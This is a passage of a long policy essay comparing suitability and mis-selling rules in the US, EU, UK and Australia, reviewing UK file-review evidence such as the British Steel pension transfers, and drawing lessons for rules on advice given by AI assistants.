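# What the track record of suitability and mis-selling rules shows about protecting users

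## What suitability rules require and what counts as mis-selling

Suitability rules require a financial firm to learn about a customer and to recommend only what fits that customer's goals, finances, knowledge and willingness to take risk. They are meant to prevent mis-selling, which means selling or recommending a financial product that does not fit the customer, or selling a product by misdescribing it. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have all rewritten their rules since 2007. The rules are also a precedent for protecting users of AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots and agents, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that the public now turns to for advice.

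In an invented example, a retired bus driver of 71 with €80,000 in savings tells an adviser at the local bank that a deposit account pays too little, but that the money must be safe. The adviser recommends putting €60,000 into a three-year note that pays 6% a year. Repayment of the €60,000 depends on the share prices of three companies. If the worst performer ends the period more than 40% below its starting price, the customer bears that share's entire fall. The note's issuer pays the bank a 2% fee. One of the shares ends the three years at half its starting price, and the driver gets back €30,000, plus the €10,800 of interest already received.

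Whether a sale counts as mis-selling depends on whether the product suited the customer at the time of sale and whether the adviser described it honestly, not on whether the customer lost money. The adviser mis-sold the note to the driver, who lost €19,200, but the recommendation would have been just as bad if all three shares had risen and the driver had collected €70,800 and never complained. A wealthy options trader who bought the same note and understood its risks would have lost the same proportion of the investment, but nobody would have mis-sold it.

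Mis-selling covers more than the suitability duty meant to prevent it. The Joint Forum, a committee of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, surveyed the rules of 11 countries in *Customer suitability in the retail sale of financial products and services* (2008). Its report counts the sale of an unsuitable product as mis-selling "whether or not a recommendation is made". In most of those countries, however, the suitability duty arose only when a firm recommended something. There, a customer who bought an unsuitable product on a bank's app without a recommendation could have been mis-sold it under the Joint Forum's definition, even though the bank had broken no suitability rule.

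### Why advice needs rules

The driver had no way to check the advice. Valuing such a note requires estimating how likely each share is to fall by 40% and how closely the three move together, and someone who could do that would have little need for the adviser. Experience would also come too late, because the note pays its interest on schedule for three years and looks like a good purchase until the last day. By then, the adviser may have left the bank.

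The bank earned €1,200 from the issuer for making the sale. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its current rule in *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), it described such conflicts as inherent in the relationship between broker and customer, but it did not conclude that commissions should be abolished. Someone who buys one investment and holds it for decades may pay less through a single commission than through a yearly advisory fee, and customers with small savings often fall below the minimum that fee-charging advisers accept. Those advisers have a conflict too, since a fee set as a percentage of assets rewards them for persuading clients to place more money with them.

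Disclosing the fee so that customers can discount the advice accordingly is a lighter remedy, but a driver who learns of the 2% fee still can't value the note. Firms also did not disclose reliably. Of the roughly 90 firms in the Joint Forum's survey, only 60% consistently told customers about conflicts of interest and pay, and among insurers only 40% did.

### The United States

For years, US brokers worked under a suitability rule from FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces their conduct rules. *2111. Suitability* divides the duty into three parts, and the driver's note could fail any of them.

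- **Reasonable basis.** The broker must understand the product's risks and rewards well enough to believe, with reason, that it suits at least some investors. An adviser who could not explain the 40% trigger would break the rule before any question about the driver came up.
- **Customer-specific.** The broker must have reason to believe that the product suits this customer, given an "investment profile" that includes age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance.
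- **Quantitative.** A series of trades must not be excessive taken together, even if each would pass alone. Suppose the adviser had moved the driver from one note to another every six months, with a fee each time. This part of the rule exists for that pattern.

A broker cannot disclaim these responsibilities. But Rule 2111 is no longer the main protection for US households. Since 30 June 2020 it has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on brokers' recommendations to retail customers (people who use the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes). It still applies to recommendations to other customers, mostly institutions.

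Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without placing its own interest ahead of the customer's. A broker satisfies this general duty by meeting four component obligations, according to *Regulation best interest* in the August 2026 version of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

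Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must state in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, the capacity in which it acts, its fees, the limits on what it can recommend and all material facts about its conflicts of interest. The care obligation closely follows the three parts of Rule 2111, but replaces "suitable" with "best interest" and requires the broker to weigh costs as well as risks and rewards. Under the conflict of interest obligation, the broker must have written policies to disclose or eliminate every conflict, reduce those that give individual advisers an incentive to act against the customer's interest, and eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on selling particular securities within a limited period. The compliance obligation requires the broker to have policies designed to ensure that it meets the other three obligations.

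The regulation does not define "best interest". A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had asked the SEC to make the phrase mean the best of the options the broker reasonably has available, and to call the duty fiduciary. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the client's interests first, and US investment advisers, a separate profession from brokers, already owe one. The SEC replied that it had drawn on fiduciary principles, but the final text does not include the word "fiduciary" or the "best available" test. A US broker therefore has to believe that the note is in the driver's best interest, but does not have to show that it was better than every other available option.

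### The European Union

The EU's main law on investment services is MiFID II, which in January 2018 replaced a first version that had applied since 2007. Its Article 25 sets three levels of protection, depending on how the sale comes about.

When a firm gives advice or manages a portfolio, it must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, and whatever it recommends must suit the client. The European rule requires the product to match both the client's risk tolerance, meaning how much investment risk they are willing to take, and their ability to bear losses (or capacity for loss), meaning how much they can lose without serious damage to their standard of living. US guidance combines the two, since FINRA describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. The European wording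 is a better model for drafters because a person can often have one without the other. A gambler with no savings, for example, is willing to take large risks but has no ability to bear losses. Before the transaction, the firm must also give retail clients a written statement of how the advice meets their needs.

When a firm gives no advice, it must instead run an appropriateness test, which checks whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the product's risks. The test does not cover the customer's goals or savings. If the customer fails or refuses to answer, the firm must warn them but may then go ahead with the sale.

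The lowest level is the execution-only exemption, which covers sales where the firm carries out the customer's order without giving advice. The firm may skip the appropriateness test if the product is simple (such as listed shares, ordinary bonds and most mainstream funds), the customer took the initiative, and the firm has clearly said it will not assess whether the product is appropriate. The driver's note is too complex to qualify, so the bank's app would ask the driver some questions about past investments, and perhaps show a warning, before offering the option to buy.

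This text nearly changed in 2026. The Retail Investment Strategy, a package that the European Commission proposed in 2023, included a directive to revise MiFID II and the EU's laws on insurance sales and investment funds. According to the law firm Linklaters, its main new element was a "value for money" requirement, under which makers and sellers of investment products would have to compare them with similar ones. Summaries from mid-2026, including Linklaters', treat the package as final and are now out of date. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) called the result a surprise. Opponents had incompatible reasons. The Social Democrat René Repasi complained that the deal left out a ban on commissions and would overwhelm consumers with information,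 while the conservative Markus Ferber objected to another layer of regulation.

*Plenary round-up* (2026), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the file has passed to the Council of member states. The Parliament and the Council could still negotiate a new text, but for now Article 25 stands unamended. The Parliament did adopt the other half of the package, a regulation that simplifies the information sheet for investment products but does not change the adviser's duty.

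### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps its suitability rule in chapter 9 of its Conduct of Business Sourcebook, known as COBS 9. A firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation is suitable for the client, and it must gather much the same information as under MiFID II. (The FCA wrote MiFID II's own version into a twin chapter, 9A, in 2018 and kept it after the UK left the EU.)

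The FCA added the Consumer Duty on top of these chapters in July 2023. It requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", and in particular to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The duty applies whether or not anybody gives advice, and it covers companies that design products as well as those that sell them. A British bank that offered the driver's note on its app would have to consider whether people like the driver were likely to buy it and be harmed, which a suitability rule does not require.

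Australia's best interests duty has bound financial advisers since 2013. Under the Corporations Act, an adviser must act in the client's best interests, give only advice that is appropriate to the client, and put the client's interests first when they conflict with the adviser's own. The first duty is broad, but an adviser can comply with it by taking a list of steps known as the safe harbour. These include identifying the client's objectives and circumstances, following up information that looks incomplete, and investigating products. In December 2023 the Australian government announced that it would remove the safe harbour.

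### From the weakest duty to the strictest

The table ranks the duties by how much each one demands of the firm in a single sale.

| Duty | Trigger | What the firm must do | If the product does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution-only exemption (MiFID II) | Customer orders a simple product unprompted | State that it will assess nothing | Sale proceeds |
| Appropriateness test (MiFID II) | Sale without advice, outside the exemption | Check knowledge and experience | Firm warns, customer may still buy |
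| Suitability (Rule 2111, MiFID II, COBS 9) | Recommendation | Have good reason to think that the product fits | Firm may not recommend it |
| Regulation Best Interest | Recommendation to a retail customer | As above, and also weigh costs, deal with conflicts and not place its own interest ahead | Firm may not recommend it |
| Best interests duty (Australia) | Personal advice to a retail client | Act in the client's interests and give them priority in any conflict | Adviser may not give the advice |
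| Fiduciary duty (US investment advisers) | The whole advisory relationship | Put the client first throughout, including after the sale | Adviser may not recommend it |

The biggest step in the table is from the second row to the third, where the firm can no longer give a warning and sell anyway. The steps further down are smaller and partly a matter of wording. A broker who must not place its own interest "ahead" of the customer's may arguably treat the two as equal, whereas an Australian adviser has to put the client first. MiFID II is also a little stricter than its label in the table suggests, because a separate article requires firms to act in their clients' best interests. The Consumer Duty has no row because it covers a firm's whole conduct towards its retail customers. It can therefore be stricter than a suitability rule when a firm sells without advice, but add little when the firm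 makes a recommendation that COBS 9 already governs.

All of these duties have limits. The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not, and several supervisors told the Joint Forum they worried about products just outside it that worked much like regulated ones. Within the perimeter, customers whom the law regards as wealthy or expert get less protection. Some regimes accept self-certification, which is a person's own unverified statement that they belong to such a group.

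### Duties about process and duties about results

Independently of that ranking, duties also differ in what they cover, which matters at least as much to somebody drafting a rule. Some cover what the firm does, such as asking the questions, disclosing the fee, writing down the reasons and maintaining a policy. Others cover whether the advice was any good. A third kind would cover how the customer ends up.

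None of these regimes guarantees the customer a good outcome. Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest both require the broker to have a "reasonable basis" for a recommendation when making it, so a later crash does not by itself prove a breach. The Consumer Duty comes closest because it refers to good outcomes, but the FCA judges firms by what was reasonable. It also accepts that a customer may suffer harm from a risk inherent in the product, if the firm reasonably believed the customer had understood and accepted that risk.

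Most suitability rules mix the first two kinds in varying proportions. FINRA emphasises the quality of the advice. In its guidance, it requires little paperwork for a plain recommendation, such as shares in a large, well-established company, and warns that documentation "does not cure an otherwise unsuitable recommendation". Australia's safe harbour puts more weight on process. An adviser who completes its steps has met the best interests duty, although the advice must separately be appropriate. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker satisfies the general duty by meeting four components, much as in a safe harbour, but one of the four depends on whether the recommendation serves the particular customer.

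Drafters favour process duties because a regulator can check them, usually through a file review, which judges advice from the firm's written records. The driver's file might well contain a completed questionnaire, a ticked box for "balanced" risk and a signed page of warnings, but no record of the adviser saying that the note was as good as a deposit. To find out what advisers say, a regulator needs mystery shopping, in which trained people pose as customers. Before the driver can receive redress, meaning compensation for mis-selling, somebody also has to judge the advice itself, because an adviser can follow every required step and still recommend the wrong note. It is harder to establish whether the rules reduced mis-selling at all than whether firms followed them.

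### Why AI assistants invite the comparison

A user-protection rule for AI assistants requires the company that provides the assistant to check, adapt, limit or flag what it tells people, so that they are not harmed by relying on it. The case for such a rule resembles the case for suitability rules. People who ask whether a lump on the neck can wait, or whether to sign a lease, often cannot judge the answer and may learn only much later that it was wrong. The provider also has its own interests, since it may earn more when people subscribe, stay longer or see advertisements. Whoever drafts the rule faces the same choices that financial regulators faced: which advice to cover, whether to treat some users as experts, how much to find out about a person before answering, and whether a warning is enough.

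The main difference is that most use of an assistant involves no product sale, and suitability rules depend on sales more than their wording suggests. Under FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111, when a broker recommends an investment to somebody who is not yet a customer, the rule applies only if that person buys through the broker's firm or the firm earns something from the purchase, however bad the recommendation was. A rule for assistants on that model would not cover the lump or the lease. To cover them, it would need some other event to trigger the duty and a measure of harm other than money lost on a product.

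## Measuring whether mis-selling fell

A fall in mis-selling could mean that a smaller share of advice is unsuitable, or that fewer people receive unsuitable advice. If half of all advisers left the market and the rest advised as badly as before, the number of victims would roughly halve while the share stayed the same. Regulators mostly publish the share, because their usual tool, the file review, measures it.

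### What each measure misses

In a file review, the regulator's staff rate each piece of advice suitable, unsuitable or unclear, which means the file lacks the information they need to decide. The rating can be wrong in either direction. An adviser who knows a client well but writes little down gets an "unclear", while the bus driver's adviser, who misdescribed the note only aloud, might pass. *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes a steelworker, given the pseudonym John, who had a company pension worth £600,000. An adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away for giving it up and guaranteed that the replacement would not lose money, but by 2020 the replacement had lost £80,000.

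A mystery shopper might have heard that guarantee, which the adviser was unlikely to write down. But shoppers work from an invented profile and usually stop before any money moves. Some of the cases that matter most are also hard to fake. A shopper can pose as a saver with €20,000 to invest, but would struggle to pose as a steelworker with 38 years' service, because the pension scheme would have to confirm the details.

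Complaints come only from customers who realise that something went wrong. In 2017 and 2018, 7,834 members of the British Steel Pension Scheme gave up a guaranteed pension for a pot of investments, about 95% of them after advice from authorised firms. *FCA publishes response to British Steel Pension Scheme complaints* puts the share of unsuitable transfers at 46%, or about 3,600 people. The FCA had written to former members and held events in Port Talbot to tell them they could complain, yet by March 2022 only 1,878 had done so. Even if all of them had received unsuitable advice, nearly half of the people with a good case had not complained. Complaint counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to advice. Claims management companies and lawyers brought 72% of the British Steel cases that reached the Financial Ombudsman Service, so the count depends partly on how hard they look for clients.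 Redress totals have the same weakness, and they also move with financial markets, because the assumptions used to calculate each payment change every three months.

Sales figures arrive sooner. In the ten years to March 2017, an average of 166 members a year transferred out of the British Steel scheme. In the next twelve months, 5,517 did. Anybody watching that number would have known to investigate, but only the scheme's trustees and administrators had it. The National Audit Office found that the FCA's routine returns from advisers did not include how many transfers they had arranged. The thirtyfold rise does not prove mis-selling, though, because many members had only just become eligible to leave, the sums on offer had gone up, and their employer was in financial trouble.

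None of these measures can show that a rule caused a change. That requires a comparison group of similar customers whom the rule did not cover during the same period. Economists have used such groups to study duties stricter than suitability, but there is no such group when a rule takes effect nationwide on one day. Evaluators can instead compare advice given before and after the rule, but this works only if they draw both samples the same way.

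### The UK file reviews

UK regulators have published reviews of files dating from 2008 to 2022. The first few, read in order, suggest a spectacular improvement.

In *Assessing suitability* (2011), the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA replaced in 2013, reviewed the 366 files that it had failed between March 2008 and September 2010. In 199 of them, just over half, the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. This helps explain how advice goes wrong but does not show how often, because the FSA did not say how many files it had checked in total. It also acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes focused on higher-risk firms. Some files came from special reviews of known problem areas, such as structured products backed by the collapsed bank Lehman Brothers.

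In June 2011 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) wrote to the heads of wealth management firms, which advise on or run portfolios for their clients. In the letter, *Wealth management review* (2011), the FSA reported that 14 of the 16 firms in its sample posed a high or medium-high risk of harm to customers. In 79% of the files, either the risk of unsuitability was high or the FSA could not tell whether the portfolio was suitable. The letter does not separate those two groups, so the share of clients with the wrong portfolio may have been well below 79%. But missing paperwork was not the only problem, because in 67% of the files the portfolio was inconsistent with the firm's own model portfolios, the client's recorded attitude to risk or the client's objectives.

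Six years later, the FCA's *Assessing Suitability Review* (2017) found that 93.1% of advice was suitable, 4.3% was unsuitable and 2.5% was unclear. It is the most careful measurement in the UK record. With the help of an outside statistician, the FCA grouped advice firms by size and picked firms at random within each group. It asked them to list their 2015 advice on pensions and investments, then chose files at random from those lists. Its staff read 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms, in most cases one per firm, and weighted the results to match the mix of advice in the market. The 95% confidence interval for the suitable share is 91.2% to 94.7%, so sampling error is small.

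Disclosure in the same files was far worse, and was acceptable in only 52.9% of them. Most of the failures were in the firm's initial statement of its charges. Some firms quoted very wide price ranges, and others gave an hourly rate without estimating the hours. Only six files contained no information about cost. Many customers received suitable advice without a proper account of what it would cost, so a regulator that checked only the disclosure rules would have concluded that the market was doing very badly.

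The drop in the failure rate from 79% in 2011 to 7% in 2017 doesn't by itself show that mis-selling fell, because changing which firms are sampled can lower the rate too. Suppose a tenth of all advice comes from bad firms, whose advice is suitable half the time, and the other firms' advice is suitable 98% of the time. A regulator that inspects only the bad firms will find that 50% of advice is suitable. If it switches to a random sample of all advice for its next review, it will find that about 93% is suitable, even though no adviser has changed anything. These numbers are invented, but the FSA's 366 failures did come partly from firms it already suspected.

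The wealth management letter is also a poor baseline because the 2017 review left out portfolios that firms manage for their clients. The FCA's *Wealth management firms and private banks* (2015) is a fairer comparison. For that review, the FCA chose 150 client files at random from 15 firms and found a high risk of unsuitability in 23% of them, according to a briefing on the legal news site JD Supra. With the unclear files included, the share was 59%, down from 79%, as the law firm RPC noted in *FCA frustrated by continuing shortcomings in wealth management sector* (2015). That is a much smaller improvement, and some of it may be better record-keeping. RPC suggested that firms may have had to redo their paperwork to show that they knew their clients.

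The rules on pay had also changed in the meantime. From the end of 2012, a package of reforms called the Retail Distribution Review banned commission on new investment advice. The FCA credited its 2017 result to those reforms, reinforced by its own supervision. That may well be right, but the FCA had no random sample from before the ban to test this. If advice did improve, a new suitability rule probably wasn't the cause, because the FSA and the FCA judged the 2008 and 2015 files against essentially the same rule, COBS 9.

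The FCA planned to repeat the exercise in 2019, using advice from 2018, partly to see how firms had implemented MiFID II, but it never did. It narrowed the second review to retirement income advice, then put it on hold in April 2020 because of the pandemic. It later dropped the review from its plans for 2021/22 in favour of other priorities, including pension transfers.

The FCA did eventually review retirement income advice again, in a different form. Its *Retirement income advice thematic review* (2024) found suitable advice in 45 of the 67 files that staff could rate, or 67%, compared with 90.9% for retirement income advice in the 2017 review. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the FCA had chosen the 24 firms for their mix of sizes and approaches, and it warned that they were not statistically representative. Readers who don't accept the rise between 2011 and 2017 as proof of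 improvement should not accept this drop as proof of decline either.

The latest figure comes from February 2025, when the FCA reported that firms had carried out 83% of the periodic suitability reviews they had promised clients, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings on suitability reviews* (2025). The firms supplied the data, and the figure doesn't measure whether the reviews reached the right conclusions.

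### Pension transfers and British Steel

A defined benefit pension pays an income for life, based on salary and years of service, and the employer bears the investment risk. A member who transfers out exchanges that income for a pot of money and takes on the risk. Reforms in 2015 made such pots much easier to spend, and the law required anyone with benefits worth more than £30,000 to take advice from an authorised adviser before transferring. Under FCA guidance, advisers should start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable.

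In October 2017, five months after announcing the 93.1% result, the FCA reported in *Our work on Defined Benefit Pension Transfers* that only 47% of 88 recommendations to transfer were suitable. Its 2018 report, *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice*, found that 48% of 154 were suitable.

Both samples came from firms that the FCA had reason to worry about. According to the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints against the FCA, the first phase of this work started with a list of firms whose transfer business seemed to be growing. The FCA looked at the first 35, contacted 22, and rated 29 files from four firms. It found 35% of the files suitable. The 2018 results also depend heavily on which firms were chosen. Four of the 18 firms supplied 32 of the 154 files, and only one of those 32 was suitable. All four gave up or restricted their transfer business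 after the FCA intervened. Without them, the suitable share rises from 48% to 60%.

The FCA's *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020) covers more of the market. The FCA assessed 85 firms that had advised on 43% of all transfers between April 2015 and September 2018. It used visits and desk reviews to identify the firms more likely to give unsuitable advice, then took files from 55 firms. This time the advice was suitable in 55% of 377 files. The FCA saw signs of improvement, since the suitable share rose from 47% for advice given in 2017 to 60% for advice given in 2018. But the share was 73% for advice given in 2015, though based on only 22 files, so whether advice improved depends on the starting year.

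The British Steel pension transfers had the worst results, with the FCA rating only 21% of the 192 it examined as suitable. In 2017 the scheme's sponsor, Tata Steel UK, separated itself from a pension fund it could no longer support. Members had until December to choose between a new scheme with smaller future increases and the Pension Protection Fund, the national safety net for pensions whose sponsor fails. About 44,000 members who had stopped building up benefits but had not yet drawn a pension could instead transfer out, if they sent in their papers by mid-February 2018. The average transfer was worth £365,000.

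The FCA later estimated that 46% of all British Steel transfers were unsuitable, almost the same as the 47% in these 192 files. Some of the files came from enforcement investigations, so they were likely to show more unsuitable transfers than a random sample would. But if the FCA's estimate draws on wider evidence than the same files, the way they were selected explains little of the 47% figure.

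The table sets the reviews side by side. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Review | Files | How the regulator chose them | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management, 2011 | From 16 firms | Wide range of firms | 21% | 79% with unclear | Not separated |
| Wealth management, 2015 | 150 | Random files from 15 firms | 41% | 23% | 37% |
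| Pension and investment advice, 2017 | 1,142 | Random firms and files | 93.1% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Pension transfers, 2017 | 88 | Targeted | 47% | 17% | 36% |
| Pension transfers, 2018 | 154 | Targeted | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Pension transfers, 2020 | 377 | Targeted, mostly very active firms | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| British Steel transfers, 2020 | 192 | Partly from enforcement cases | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| Retirement income, 2024 | 67 | Mix of 24 firms | 67% | 11% | 22% |

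### Why the same rule gave such different results

Part of the answer is targeting, and part is that the transfer reviews looked mainly at recommendations to transfer. The figures include few files in which the adviser told the client to stay, advice that was mostly right on the FCA's view of transfers. In the British Steel case, 79% of the members who took advice went on to transfer. As a rough correction, if everyone who stayed had received good advice, about 37% of all the advice was unsuitable. The same correction gives about 12% for the 2020 sample, based on advisers across the market recommending a transfer in roughly 70% of cases. Both figures are still well above the 4.3% in the random sample.

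The rest of the gap probably reflects the kind of decision. Dozens of ordinary funds might suit a given saver, so even a careless adviser will often recommend a suitable one. A member of a defined benefit scheme should usually stay in it, but most British Steel advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred. The commission ban did not cover these fees because clients paid them, not product providers. The same weakness appears to a lesser degree in the 2017 sample, where one of the two main faults the FCA found was advice to give up valuable guarantees without good reason.

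The British Steel transfers were also rushed. The FCA identified about 369 firms that had advised members, 235 of them on fewer than ten transfers each, and many had little experience of handling large numbers of transfers. Some saved time by giving everybody much the same advice. Others put too much weight on the member's wish to leave. Many members wanted to leave because they distrusted Tata and had heard rumours that the Pension Protection Fund would cost them a lot of money. Under a suitability rule, an adviser is expected to say no to a client in that state of mind, but here the adviser would have lost a fee by doing so.

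The Pensions Regulator, the steelworkers' union Community and the scheme's administrators told the National Audit Office that they had not foreseen so many transfers and had expected compulsory advice to prevent harm.

The FCA and the Complaints Commissioner still disagree about whether the FCA should have foreseen the harm. The Commissioner concluded that the harm was foreseeable and the rules inadequate, citing fees that depended on a transfer, low qualification standards and the lack of data on transfers. The FCA rejects that finding, maintaining that British Steel was unique and that it had no "actionable intelligence" before November 2017. The file reviews support the Commissioner on foreseeability, since by early 2016 the FCA had found suitable advice in only 35% of the first transfer files it reviewed. But the FCA is right that British Steel was unusual, since the share of unsuitable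 advice there was almost three times that in the 2020 sample.

The random sample could not have given a warning, because it took only one file from most firms. A small firm that was mis-selling to hundreds of people would have looked much like one that had made a single mistake. The sample also counted each piece of advice equally, however much money was at stake. A market in which 93% of advice is suitable can still contain a town where nearly half the pension transfers are unsuitable. To find such places, a regulator also needs targeted reviews, though these reveal little about the market as a whole.

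The number of bad transfers has very probably fallen since then, but mainly because there are fewer transfers. According to FCA data published by the National Audit Office, advisers recommended a transfer to 70,761 people in the year to September 2018 and to 20,155 in the year to September 2021. If 17% of the 2018 recommendations were unsuitable, as in the 2020 sample, about 12,000 people received unsuitable advice that year. The 2021 figure would be as high only if 60% of that year's recommendations were unsuitable. But the number of firms offering transfer advice also more than halved, so people who would be better off transferring now have fewer advisers to ask.

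### What is missing for the European Union

The UK figures are also evidence about EU law, because the UK was a member state when the advisers gave most of this advice, and COBS 9 put MiFID's suitability requirements into the UK rulebook. The cancelled repeat of the 2017 review would have allowed a comparison of advice before and after MiFID II, at least in one country.

The European Commission's 2022 EU-wide study of disclosure, inducements and suitability rules included mystery shopping. A single round of visits can show how advisers behave under MiFID II, but not whether they behaved worse before it.

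No published study seems to isolate the effect of MiFID's suitability rules on mis-selling. Doing so would be hard because each version of the law applied across the EU from a single date, which left no member state as a comparison group, and each changed other rules for investment firms at the same time. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 93.1% is due to the suitability rules, though the lack of a study is not evidence that they failed.

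Someone drafting a rule for AI assistants could avoid much of this problem by measuring before the rule takes effect. Testers can put the same thousand questions to an assistant in the month before and the month after, at little cost, and saved conversations are far better records than advisers' files. The same assistant is often available in countries without the rule, so those countries may provide a comparison group. The comparison would fail if the provider changed the product everywhere at once, and testers could mistake the effect of an unrelated model update for an effect of the rule. Conversation records also would not show whether somebody acted on bad medical or legal advice. Because most conversations are harmless, testers would need both a random sample and a second sample targeted at subjects where a wrong answer can ruin somebody.

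## Deciding which advice the rule covers

Suitability duties usually begin with a recommendation, so an adviser's choice of words can determine how much protection the customer gets. If the bus driver's adviser had only handed over a brochure and mentioned that the bank also sold a note paying 6%, the bank would not have had to judge whether the note suited the driver, who could still have bought it and lost the same €19,200.

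### What counts as a recommendation

Neither FINRA's Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest defines "recommendation". Under FINRA's guidance, the test is whether a reasonable person would hear a suggestion to act or to refrain from acting. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock about advice in chatbot conversations, describes the usual US meaning as a personalised "call to action" to buy, sell or hold specific securities.

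The EU and the UK use a narrower term, "personal recommendation". Under their definition, a firm makes one when it recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular investment, and either presents that step as suitable for the person or bases it on the person's circumstances. An adviser who knows nothing about a customer but says "this would suit you" has therefore made a personal recommendation, and has probably broken the suitability rule by not asking questions first.

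The table shows how a bank employee's choice of words would probably change whether the rule applies. Regulators look at the whole conversation, so the surrounding sentences could change the result for any of these examples.

| What the bank says | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| "Notes like this repay less if one of the shares falls too far." | Information | Information |
| "We have a three-year note that pays 6%." | Probably information | Probably information |
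| "People in your position usually buy this note." | Probably a recommendation | Probably a personal recommendation |
| "This note would suit you." | Recommendation | Personal recommendation |
| "You should move your savings into shares that pay high dividends." | Recommendation of a strategy | General advice, because it names no particular investment |
| "Our analysts rate this note a buy" (on a public website) | Probably information | Not personal, because it addresses the public |

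As the example about dividends shows, FINRA's rule covers investment strategies as well as individual securities. A European adviser, by contrast, can steer a customer towards a whole class of risky investments without triggering the suitability duty, as long as the customer picks the product. For somebody with little money to lose, the choice of class may matter more than the choice of product.

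### How firms and supervisors handled the line

Recommending a product costs a firm money. The firm has to question the customer, compare products and record its reasons, and it may owe redress if the advice turns out to be bad. Selling without advice avoids most of that work.

A firm that finds the duty too expensive can switch to execution-only sales, typically through an app. That may be fine for customers who know what they want and would rather not pay for advice. Or the firm can keep its advisers, remove the word "recommend" from their scripts, and later deny that they gave advice, which leaves customers facing the same sales pressure without the protection.

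The *MiFID Suitability Requirements Peer Review Report* (2016), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, examined how national supervisors enforced the definition of advice in 2013 and 2014. An assessment group sent a questionnaire to the supervisors of all 31 countries in the European Economic Area and visited seven of them. Most supervisors consistently classified three scenarios that needed some interpretation, which showed that they understood the definition. But they had done little to check whether clients were receiving advice, or believed that they were. When the group asked about their own checks, supervisors too often quoted the directive and ESMA's guidance back to it.

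Only the Spanish and Polish supervisors had contacted clients to ask whether they thought they had received advice. A few others, including the British and the French, had used mystery shopping. Yet most supervisors had reason to look harder, because they said they had come across firms giving advice without authorisation.

Some had worked out tests that did not rely on the firm's own description of its service:

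- **Belgium** was suspicious of firms that claimed to sell without advice but met customers face to face. It looked for advisory language, for questions that went beyond what an execution-only sale requires, and for contact with clients about particular sales campaigns.
- **France** told firms that if a client legitimately felt they had received advice, the firm should be treated as having given it.
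- **Germany** compared each firm's share of sales without advice with that of similar firms, and inspected the outliers. It also read sales scripts. After a whistleblower reported one firm's scripts, a formal investigation ended in twelve reprimands.

The French test is the hardest to get around by rewording a script, but ESMA cautioned that asking clients about their perceptions is subjective. Customers have a reason to remember advice if they lost money, but may not care if they made money. The German comparison doesn't rely on customers' memories, but supervisors can only use it to decide where to look.

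Very few supervisors collected figures on how firms sold their products, so it is unknown how many sales were moved outside the suitability duty. Many supervisors expected online selling to grow, and two cited the rising cost of advice under MiFID II as one reason. This is weak evidence that firms moved sales outside the duty, because online services include automated advice, which the suitability rules fully cover.

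### Targeted support in the UK

A sharp line also discourages help that would benefit customers. Suppose a British bank sees that a 35-year-old customer has kept £40,000 in a low-interest account for ten years. The bank can explain what inflation does to cash, but if it suggests a particular fund, it takes on the whole suitability duty, which may cost more than it will ever earn from the customer. So the bank says nothing useful, and the customer may not be able to get full advice elsewhere either. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026).

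The FCA's Advice Guidance Boundary Review tried to deal with this by helping more people get help "at a price they can afford", as the FCA's *AI for growth* puts it. It led to targeted support, a new regime that lets firms with the right permission make a recommendation to a group of consumers with shared characteristics. The bank could define a group, such as people under 50 with more than £20,000 in cash and no plans to spend it soon, and suggest the same diversified fund to everyone in it. The bank would have to judge whether the fund makes sense for the group and whether the customer belongs to it, but not whether the fund is right for that customer in every respect.

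The risk is that a customer fits the group's definition but differs from its other members in a way that matters. If the 35-year-old also owes £15,000 on credit cards, almost any adviser would say to pay that off before investing. The bank could add "no expensive debt" to the definition, but each extra condition requires another question, and with enough questions the bank is giving full advice again. Firms, unsurprisingly, like the idea. In Portfolio Adviser's *‘An essential guiding light for firms’*, a representative of the fund manager Fidelity predicted clearer nudges at key moments and better long-term decisions. The regime is too new to have a track record.

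### Whether chatbots already give regulated advice

General-purpose AI assistants complicate this arrangement because they can be more personal than targeted support while facing none of its rules. A user can give an assistant their age, debts, pension statement and plans, then ask which fund to buy. The assistant can answer that individual without any regulatory permission, while a bank with permission for targeted support makes suggestions to groups.

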